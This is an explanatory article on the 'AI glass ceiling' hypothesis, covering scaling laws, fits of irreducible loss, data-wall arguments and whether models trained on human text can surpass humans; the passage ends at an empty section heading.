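# The "AI glass ceiling" hypothesis: can limits on data or compute stop AI short of general intelligence?

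## What the hypothesis claims

The "AI glass ceiling" hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems improved by adding data and computing power will stall below artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most or all human intellectual tasks at human level. Its supporters most often point to a shortage of data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people have written, and the supply of that text is limited. The opposing view, the scaling hypothesis, holds that bigger models with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities until they match and then surpass people. Many researchers hold views between these two, and much of the public disagreement over "walls" arises because people use the word to mean different things.

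### How developers make a language model

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. It calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the parameters on many texts so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody needs to label the texts, because they already contain the right answers. This is why developers could use so much of the internet for pretraining, and why the supply of text matters.

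One small example is nanochat, a recipe by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for building a chatbot from scratch. A developer who followed it posted the details of one run on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model has about 561 million parameters and was trained on 11.2 billion tokens, twenty for each parameter. Researchers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to correct the parameters. The run therefore takes 6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the whole recipe takes about four hours on eight rented Nvidia chips and costs roughly $100.

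Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Karpathy's *microgpt*, an even smaller program, cuts the procedure down to 200 lines of code. Its toy model has 4,192 parameters and learns from 32,000 names, with 27 possible tokens: the letters of the alphabet and a marker for where a name begins or ends. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Blind guessing gives each token a 1 in 27 chance, for a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is about 2.37, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide. The right token now gets a probability of around 9 per cent (a geometric average), up from under 4. For larger models, researchers often give the loss in bits per character or per byte of text. The nanochat developer put its loss at about 0.81 bits per byte in details posted before the run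 had finished.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text and poor at answering a question. Nanochat then trains it on conversations, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and can finish with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a copy of the nanochat documentation on GitHub lists scores of 2.5 per cent after the first of these later stages, 4.6 per cent after the next and 7.6 per cent after RL. These scores are low, as one would expect for $100. But the last gain needed only problems with checkable answers, with no further worked solutions from people, so how far such gains extend matters a great deal to the hypothesis. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI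 to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that at the frontier the later stages, often built on artificial RL tasks, have begun to match and overtake pretraining in their use of compute.

### Four claims in a chain

In its strong form, the hypothesis says that AI stops short of general intelligence and that no change of training method will rescue it. This takes four claims, and all of them have to be true:

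1. Usable data stops growing.
2. Performance then levels off.
3. It levels off below general intelligence.
4. No other source of learning gets past that level.

The first claim concerns the "data wall", the point at which developers can no longer enlarge their training sets with new, useful human-made data. Genewein and colleagues consider it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of new, useful text, but say that images, audio and especially video may last longer. If those sources, or daily conversations between chatbots and their users, supply enough data, the first claim is false and the argument fails at its first step.

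Even if the data runs out, performance could still rise, because developers can build larger models, train them on the same text again, or find better algorithms. According to estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year over the past decade. But reducing the compute needed does not by itself let a model learn more from the same text. Anyone who denies the second claim has to show that a fixed stock of text can produce better performance.

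The third claim is that AI will plateau below human level. A plateau above that level might matter a great deal to people who expect superintelligence, but it would not support the glass ceiling hypothesis.

Most of the present disagreement is over the fourth claim. Genewein and colleagues list possible ways around the data wall: text that models write themselves, simulations, RL, games that a system plays against itself, and new methods that learn more from less. At least one must work widely enough to carry a system to *general* ability. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) objects that developers show off their newer "reasoning" systems on mathematics and coding because they can generate huge amounts of verified data in those fields, which they can't do for the open-ended real world.

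The strong version requires all four claims to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the strong version a chance of about 41 per cent. The first claim can also be about compute instead of data (the supply of chips, electricity or money stops growing), and the other three then follow in the same order.

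### Three things people call a ceiling

The label comes from "Artificial Intelligence's Glass Ceiling", an opinion piece David Magerman wrote for The Information when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot were new. He opens with a warning, unrelated to data, against trusting such systems with complex tasks unsupervised, because in the history of AI carefully built prototypes have tended to do far better than the products that followed. Others have since applied the phrase to the limits of pretraining, as Parsers VC's *The Glass Ceiling of AI* does. "Data wall" and "scaling wall" are more common names. The "wall" goes back to Marcus's March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall"; *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall*, a journalist's essay, credits him with the phrase.

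Whatever the name, it covers three situations that have quite different consequences.

A **hard ceiling** is a level of ability that no further data or compute of the given kind can raise. Some hard ceilings do exist. Genewein and colleagues point to limits from physics and the theory of computation, and to a mathematical bound on how much any learner can gain from a given amount of experience. These limits are well above human ability, and the glass ceiling hypothesis requires a much lower one. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least where many systems work together.

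A **slowdown** is progress that continues at a rising cost per step. It delays general intelligence but does not rule it out. Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (2024) argues that super general intelligence may arrive more slowly than its proponents expect, and that methods other than ever larger data sets may yet get past the data wall. A steep enough slowdown would have the same practical effect as a hard ceiling, since a laboratory whose every step costs ten times the last will go from $100 million to $1 trillion in four steps. However, cheaper chips or better algorithms can undo a slowdown but not a hard ceiling.

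The remaining case is the **limit of one method**, which another method escapes. AI has met many such limits. According to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), most computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 won by massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time the older approach did plateau, but an observer who concluded from this that machines would never play Go well would have been wrong, because only the method was limited.

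Most of the well-known "wall" statements are of this last sort. The newsletter AI Snake Oil says there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Marcus declares only *pure* scaling a failure, and he ends by urging investors to back new ideas. Neither statement asserts the fourth claim. Both are also closer to the laboratories' views than their tone suggests. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's mix of pretraining, fine-tuning and extra computation when answering will not reach human-level AGI. They expect researchers to add the missing parts, such as the ability to keep learning after training ends, and they expect the ceiling on the present method to prompt more radical changes. Other remarks are too vague to classify. When the investor Marc Andreessen said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities",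 he could have meant any of the three.

### Which general intelligence?

Whether a plateau lies below AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they regard a system at the level of human experts across a broad range of tasks as already on the way to superintelligence. Their bar corresponds to "Competent AGI" on a five-level scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2024. If progress stopped at a system that could do the work of a middling accountant, translator or programmer but never that of a leading scientist, the third claim would be false under the median-human definition but true under one that requires the best human performance.

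The choice between "most" tasks and "all" tasks matters just as much, because machine abilities are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start. A system that can prove new theorems but cannot learn an unfamiliar job over a few months might meet the "most" standard but would certainly fail the "all" standard.

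The Legg-Hutter score measures intelligence without setting a threshold. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but Genewein and colleagues use it for orientation because it treats intelligence as a continuum on which "human level" is one rather arbitrary region. They place superintelligence (ASI) much further along, at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AI that plateaued anywhere between the median person and that level would fall short of superintelligence but still refute the glass ceiling hypothesis in its usual form.

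### The opposing view

Two texts make different arguments for scaling. In one, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to him to scale without limit. He makes no such claim about text, and he ends by saying he wants agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. Language models fit his argument only partly, since their learning method is general but their content comes from human discoveries. One can accept everything in the essay and still believe in a data wall. The essay mainly weakens the fourth claim.

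The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) defends the bolder position in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3. That OpenAI model has 175 billion parameters, took roughly 8,000 times the compute of the nanochat run, and improved on its predecessor about as much as expected from earlier trends. According to the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Gwern contrasts this with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which AGI needs the right algorithms, researchers must find them piece by piece, and scale then makes each piece stronger.

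Gwern explains why predicting text should lead to intelligence by tracing what a model learns as its loss falls. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings that to around 5, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and associations between words to just under 3. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and every further tenth of a bit is harder to achieve than the one before. Between 1 and 2 bits, a few sentences at a time sound human. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7. (The $100 nanochat run's 0.81 looks close to that, but losses measured on different texts shouldn't be compared.) The remaining gap consists of things that are difficult to learn and barely lower the loss. Always matching "she" to a woman's name saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that someone in the story died ten sentences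 ago saves far less. Gwern argues that a model that closed the gap would have to reason, because nothing else would predict those last characters.

Gwern, the best-known opponent of the glass ceiling hypothesis, did not find this argument convincing on its own. He wrote that it might take "more text than exists" for models to learn from such faint signals, or that the models might be broken in some basic way and level off at poor performance. These worries are the hypothesis's second and third claims. GPT-3's results persuaded him that neither had come true so far. He also recognized that one can infer little about a model's abilities from its loss. Extending the trend, he projected that up to 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, but he said he did not know what a model could do at that level.

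Sceptics point to the same gap. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay from the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, says enthusiasts start from the premise that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss without new ideas. Its author expected the models to get better at writing text that *sounds* like abstract reasoning, but expected little to come of it. Marcus also distinguishes predicting words in a sentence from comprehension.

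### What each kind of evidence can settle

Counts of the world's text, chips and power stations are relevant to the first claim. Researchers can use them to estimate when AI will reach the data wall, but not what will happen to performance afterwards. Studying that requires both scaling laws and experiments in which researchers deliberately limit a model's training text. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict loss from model size, data and compute. The experiments are the best way to isolate the second claim, though they usually use models far smaller than the leading ones. Neither method shows where a plateau would lie on a scale of human ability, because both mainly concern loss.

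The third claim rests on theory about whether a learner can surpass the people it learns from, and on the weaknesses of current systems. A weakness that persists while everything else improves is better evidence than one nobody has yet tried to fix. Experiments with machine-written text and reinforcement learning test the fourth claim. In these experiments, the range of tasks that improve matters as much as the size of the improvement.

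The record of frontier models can show that performance had not levelled off by a given date. It is much less useful for explaining why, because developers change data, compute and method together. Expert forecasts combine every step of the argument into a single number, and they deserve weight only to the extent that the forecasters have interpreted the other evidence correctly.

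## What scaling laws predict when data stops growing

A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers fit scaling laws to many small runs and use them to forecast how a bigger model will perform, mainly to decide how to divide a budget between model size and data. The laws are also relevant to the hypothesis's second claim, that performance levels off, because they can be used to calculate the loss a model would approach if it kept growing while the amount of data stayed fixed.

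### How the laws developed

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three stretches. With very little data, a model can hardly do better than guess. In the long middle stretch, the error follows a power law, so every doubling of the data cuts it by the same percentage. Finally, the curve flattens because flaws such as mislabelled examples leave errors that more data cannot remove. The team produced this flat stretch in toy problems but did not reach it in any real application. According to a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), language needs more data than other fields because its learning curves fall more slowly.

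For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, and doubling the data cut it by a little over 6 per cent. Increasing only one of the two brought diminishing returns. Their formula allows the loss to fall to zero. They knew this was impossible, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but they saw no sign that their models were nearing the true minimum.

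Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. A shortage of text would then have been a distant worry. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the 2022 advice. It also summarises two studies that attribute the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to technical choices, such as which parameters to count and how to tune the training procedure at each size.

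Much of the current concern about a data wall comes from this correction. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a model with one trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. Loss is the average per token, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) instead of bits.

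E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor of the text would have. A/Nᵃ, the size term, is the loss added because the model is too small to represent every pattern in the language. B/Dᵇ, the data term, is the loss added because the model learns from a finite sample in a finite number of training steps. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

The 2022 paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With an exponent of 0.28, halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data. For a run the size of the $100 nanochat model (561 million parameters, 11.2 billion tokens), the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.43 + 0.63 = 2.75. Enlarging that model without adding text could reduce the predicted loss by at most 0.43.

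These numbers describe one training recipe on one kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory for simpler cases suggests exponents of about one half, well above those they measured, and urged researchers to find methods that raise the exponents. A higher b would let a model learn more from the same text. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the formula also assumes that every token is new to the model, so it does not cover repeated passes over the data.

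### A fixed stock of text and an unlimited model

If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the size term vanishes and the loss approaches E + B/Dᵇ. With the 2022 values, the data term is about 0.084 at 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It is about 0.036 at 300 trillion, which is close to a well-known estimate of all usable public text. The loss therefore cannot fall below 1.77 with the smaller stock or 1.73 with the larger. The second claim holds in the narrow sense that pretraining loss levels off when data stops growing, however large the model.

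This conclusion is partly built into the formula. Any law with a term that depends on data alone will produce such a floor, and Kaplan and colleagues chose their equation partly so that it would. But when they trained ever larger models on a small, fixed set of text, they also saw the loss stop improving and the models begin to overfit, that is, to learn quirks of the training text that did not carry over to new text.

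The height of the floor is much less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper by converting the colour of each point back into a loss. The published formula did not fit these results. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed, and the paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical data set. The published margins of error were also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 runs to justify them.

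Their refit gives E = 1.82, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. With these values, the data term is about 0.032 at 15 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion, less than half the earlier figures, but the floor rises to 1.85 and 1.83. Going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would now lower the loss by only 0.02, which is less than the standard error of 0.03 on E. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the refit gives a loss of 1.89, so unlimited growth in model size would lower it by only 0.04.

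Other fits give different values for the floor, E. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a different collection of web text, and its coefficients give an E of 1.87. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026), a study from Meta, refitted the recovered Chinchilla runs with slightly different settings and got 1.91. Estimates of E from largely the same set of experiments have therefore been 1.69, 1.82 and 1.91, a spread several times the size of the data term.

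All of these floors also lie far outside the measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens. Fifteen trillion tokens is 30 times that token limit and 300 trillion is 600 times it, and the example also assumes a model of unlimited size. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) tested how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it only to the lower-compute Chinchilla runs and using it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute. The formula described the runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions for held-out runs were clearly worse and deteriorated further as the compute gap widened.

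Videau and colleagues think the shape of the formula is partly to blame. Because Chinchilla's law adds the size term to the data term, it implies that a larger model brings the same benefit however much text it reads. In the runs they analysed, enlarging both together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They therefore raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

loss = E + (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ

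When k is 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. On Meta's own grid of 134 runs, the best-fitting k was about 0.31. The new law then predicted the loss of three held-out runs with an average error of 0.7 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for Chinchilla's. Those runs used about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid. An error of 5 per cent on a loss near 2 is about 0.1, which is more than the whole data term in the examples above. But on the original Chinchilla runs, the two laws perform about equally well.

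The table shows what each fit implies for a model of unlimited size. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the last column is the most informative.

| Law and fit | Irreducible loss E | Loss at 15 trillion tokens | Loss at 300 trillion tokens | Gain from 20 times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 values | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 0.05 |
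| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 1.82 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 0.02 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 text | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla's formula on Meta's runs | 1.75 | 1.81 | 1.77 | 0.04 |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled formula on the same runs | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.16 |

The last two rows matter most because they come from the same training runs. Changing the formula lowers E from 1.75 to 1.14 and makes additional text more than four times as valuable. On the Farseer runs, another published set, the same change lowers E from 0.45 to almost zero. Videau and colleagues explain that none of the runs reaches the scale at which loss stops falling, so the measurements cannot separate a constant floor from a term that is still shrinking slowly. They do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. Any particular irreducible loss quoted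 as the limit of pretraining therefore depends on the choice of formula.

None of this undermines the original use of scaling laws, which is deciding how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit agrees with Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Finding a ceiling is harder because it requires knowing the shape of the curve far beyond the runs people have tried, whereas dividing a budget well only requires knowing its slopes near those runs.

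### Why the curves are power laws

Theorists could say more about whether the power law will last if they understood why loss follows one. One explanation assumes that examples differ in only d independent ways, like points on a d-dimensional surface, and that a model handles a new case by interpolating between the nearest examples it has seen. Halving the distance between neighbours takes twice as many examples on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent inversely proportional to d. In a common version the exponent is 4/d, so the refitted value of 0.366 would correspond to about eleven dimensions. If this explanation is right, progress continues as long as new examples fill the gaps, but each step needs many times more examples than the last.

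Another explanation, developed by Michaud and colleagues, treats prediction as a long list of separate skills, from spelling "the" to continuing a proof in topology. They rank the skills by how often text requires them and assume that the frequency of the nth skill is proportional to 1/n¹⁺ˢ, for some positive number s. A model learns a skill once it has seen enough examples, so more data lets it learn rarer skills. The number of skills learned grows as D to the power 1/(1+s), where D is the amount of data. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of the skills not yet learned, and it shrinks as D to the power −s/(1+s), which is again a power law.

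With the refitted exponent, s is about 0.58. A model trained on twenty times as much text would then learn nearly seven times as many skills, even though its loss would fall by only 0.02. Gwern made a similar point, that the last fractions of a bit can matter even though they barely change the average. For example, a research mathematician might need an ability that is needed only once in a billion tokens of text.

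The simple version of this theory does not fit the measurements well, though. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the size exponent a should equal s, which is 0.58, but Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.35. The list of skills is safer to treat as a possible explanation for smooth curves than as an established account of how models work internally.

Li and Maddison describe a more formal theory with the same kind of long tail. It assumes that the data has an enormous number of hidden features, whose variation and contribution to the right answer both fall off as power laws. A learner sees only a compressed version with N dimensions and has D examples to learn from. Its expected error is the sum of unavoidable noise, a term that shrinks as a power of N, a term that shrinks as a power of D, and extra noise from the training procedure. Without the last term, this has the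 form of Chinchilla's formula. Researchers have found power laws in the curvature of the loss in real language models, which is consistent with the theory's assumption about the features.

In all these accounts, gains slow down as data grows but never suddenly stop. With a fixed stock of text, however, the list of skills does have a cut-off, because a model cannot learn a skill that appears too rarely in that text. Whether the model could practise the missing skills elsewhere is the subject of the fourth claim. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), a thesis, reports that the theoretical work of the time explained the power law but not the levelling-off at low error, which is the part that matters most to the hypothesis.

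### From loss to ability

A model that reached the irreducible loss, E, exactly would still often be wrong about the next word, because texts contain things no reader could foresee, such as the name a novelist picks for a character, the digits of a phone number or the score of last night's match. E measures this unpredictability, which varies with the kind of text and how a program divides it into tokens. E is not a limit on intelligence. A model at E would use everything the preceding words reveal about the next one, which no person manages. It would have nothing left to learn from the task, and it could reach that point well above human ability.

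The data term is more relevant to the glass ceiling. It represents predictable patterns that the model did not have enough text to learn, some of which general intelligence might require. The formula does not specify which patterns are missing, so a gap of 0.03 could reflect missing knowledge of obscure place names or an inability to notice a flaw in a long argument.

Sceptics of scaling object more broadly that the laws forecast only how well a model predicts text. People who expect AGI from scale are counting on new abilities, and nobody has found an equally regular law for when those appear. The sceptics add that if models can only do the kinds of task found in their training text, their abilities will stop growing once more text adds no new kinds of task, even if the loss is still falling slowly.

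The objection is right that falling loss does not guarantee better performance on a task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time almost never succeeds, and at 95 per cent it still succeeds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At 99 per cent the success rate is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent. Someone who watched only the final score could mistake the long flat stretch for a ceiling and then be surprised by the sudden leap, even though accuracy on each step had improved steadily.

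The missing law therefore removes one reason to be confident that models will keep gaining abilities, but gives no reason to think they will stop. The case for a plateau depends entirely on the further premise that models cannot go beyond the tasks in their training text, and loss curves cannot test that premise.

Experiments that report both loss and test scores show that the two are only loosely connected. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the 2022 formula gives losses of about 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of less than 0.06. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Lovelace and colleagues found almost the same gap in loss between two much smaller models trained for several passes over 500 million tokens. There, the model with the lower loss did slightly worse on average across 19 language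 tasks, though the difference was small and could be noise. Still, a developer who knew only that a new model's loss would be 0.06 lower could not have predicted whether its scores would improve markedly or not at all.

A model's loss on one kind of text helps predict its loss on another. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on pages linked from Reddit and tested them on other sources, including books and Wikipedia. Loss on these sources was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as loss on the Reddit-linked pages fell. This suggests that the models were learning more than the quirks of their training set, though the test measured only how well they predicted text that people had written.

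In 2023 Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", a way to estimate a model's ability from its loss without using benchmarks. It imagines a perfect judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If E really is the unpredictability of human writing, then the amount by which a model's loss exceeds E is the average evidence the judge gets from each token. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 4.6 units of evidence in total (the natural logarithm of 100). If a model's excess loss is 0.1, the judge would reach those odds after about 46 tokens. A model that could pass for human over a 10,000-token article would need an excess loss of only 0.00046. Such a model could presumably do whatever thinking goes into writing an article, so the compute needed to reach that loss should be an upper bound on the compute needed for human-like intellectual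 work.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, the bound is about 10³⁸ FLOP, which is out of reach for any foreseeable computer. That figure assumes an ideal judge, and real judges are far from perfect. If a human expert needs 25 times as much evidence as the ideal judge, the bound falls to about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 70 million times lower. Nobody has a firm value for that factor, which affects the bound more than anything in the training data does.

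The same calculation can be used to estimate the effect of a data wall. With 300 trillion tokens and a model of unlimited size, the refit leaves an excess loss of 0.011, so the perfect judge would need more than 400 tokens to recognise the model. The human expert would need around 11,000, the length of a long article. At 15 trillion tokens, the expert would need fewer than 4,000. These figures are weak evidence, because they use the formula hundreds of times beyond its measured range and depend on an excess loss smaller than the uncertainty in E. At most, they show that a model whose loss has levelled off could still produce writing that people would find hard to tell from their own.

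Even with perfect measurements, the direct approach could not establish a ceiling. It estimates what would be enough for human-like work, so a model that falls short of the target might still be able to do that work. For example, a program that proves theorems in an odd style would fail the judge's test immediately, even if it were a better mathematician than most people. The approach also uses human writing as its standard, so it doesn't show whether a system trained on that writing can do better than the people who wrote it.

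## Can a system trained on human work surpass humans?

A language model learns from what people have written, so many people conclude that it cannot become more capable than they are. Their argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people actually wrote.
2. The best possible score therefore goes to a model whose probabilities match human writing exactly.
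3. Such a model writes as people write, with the same mistakes in the same proportions.
4. So no amount of human text, and no amount of compute spent on it, can lift a model above human level.

Even if every step of the argument held, the ceiling would be at human level, not below it. A system that could reproduce the work of any writer on any subject would easily meet the median-human definition of AGI. The argument therefore needs a further premise to support the glass ceiling hypothesis, for example that people never write some of their skills down, or that a model copies the products of human thought without acquiring the ability behind them.

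The Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation* describes an experiment by Yiu and colleagues that gives some early support to the idea of copying without ability. They asked people how to draw a circle without a compass and offered a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. Most people chose the teapot, which looks nothing like a compass but can do its job. Five language models scored between 59 and 83 per cent on a companion task that called only for imitation, much as people did, but were far worse at finding the unconventional tool. The models date from around 2023, and choosing among three objects is a small test, so the result is better evidence about those models than about a general limit.

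### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the argument for a cap overlooks that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Its author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model that has read only "8633" must factor the number to predict what comes next, which is harder than multiplying. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product when the primes are hundreds of digits long. The same problem arises with a list of passwords, each preceded by its hash, a scrambled version that a computer can produce instantly but cannot practically reverse.

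Ordinary text contains milder versions of this difficulty. The results section of a scientific paper reports what researchers learned only by running an experiment. A writer can spend a day on a paragraph, while a model has to predict each token after a fixed number of calculations. Some text also records the work of machines. If the training set includes games between chess programs, the best way to predict the moves is to play chess better than any person, even if a person posted the games.

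Predicting human mistakes also takes skill. To predict which mistake a pupil will make in a long division problem, a model must represent both the correct method and what the pupil has misunderstood. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors convincingly but need not be prone to them herself.

Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, but the model may not actually improve. Yudkowsky wrote that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", and several readers objected that he was comparing perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. People also face tasks at which they could always get better, such as predicting what their eyes will see next. One reviewer thought Yudkowsky had retreated in the comments to a weaker claim, that human ability is not enough to solve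 the prediction task completely. The weaker claim still refutes step 4, because it removes the reason for expecting progress to stop at human level in particular. But it gives no estimate of how far a real model will get with finite parameters and text. For example, a model might never learn to factor large numbers, because doing so would lower the loss on only a handful of web pages, and partly learning it would barely lower the loss even there.

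Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also cautions against reading too much into the training task. A language model predicts tokens in the same sense that a human brain predicts its next sensory input, and describing the brain that way does little to settle what people can think about.

A model may also have learned more than its answers reveal. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model trained on astronomical records that has learned a cycle no astronomer noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model gives the answer an astronomer would give. If the user instead enters the start of an observation log, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model should use the cycle, because the real observations followed it. Step 3 would then hold for the first prompt and fail for the second.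 The example is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this.

### Learning from many people at once

The argument for a cap also relies on a single "human level", as if one person had written all the text. Cunningham's formal model includes several ways a system that learns from many people could outperform each of them. The simplest is specialisation. People write mostly about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will sound like a hydrologist on questions about water and an entomologist on questions about insects, while no single person has both kinds of expertise.

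A model can sometimes also answer a question that none of its sources could. Suppose two farmers each get 15 tonnes from a field with fertiliser and irrigation. One left out the fertiliser and got 9 tonnes, and the other left out the irrigation and got 11. Neither knows what the field would yield with no fertiliser or irrigation. If the two effects add up, a system that has read both farmers' notes can work out that fertiliser adds 6 tonnes and irrigation adds 4, so the field would yield 5 tonnes without them. In Cunningham's algebra example, two people likewise each learn one of the numbers needed to answer a third question.

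How impressive this is depends on what "superhuman" means. In Cunningham's weakest sense, a model makes smaller errors than people do on average. In a stronger sense, it beats the best single person over a whole range of questions, and in the strongest, it beats the person who answers each question best. He thinks imitation can easily meet the lower standards by averaging out errors and pooling expertise. To meet the highest, a model has to combine facts that no one person knew all of, start from better assumptions than people do, or exploit tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain.

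Tacit knowledge matters because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. One model trained on human ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. Cunningham points out that the human summarisers may not have been working to the raters' criteria, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The model also did more than imitate human writing, because it learned from people's judgements of summaries as well as from text they had written.

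Under the same model, imitation can also make answers worse. If people write confidently about subjects they don't understand, their guesses dilute the experts' answers. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as facts, presumably because most people who write about Virgos believe in astrology. If people leave out much of what they have observed, an AI trained on their writing has less information than they did. On some tasks, such as saying what an ordinary sentence means, the human answer is correct by definition, so an AI can't do better. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence of superhuman performance from imitation, partly because many tests used human answers as the answer key and so could not have detected it.

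### The transcendence theorem

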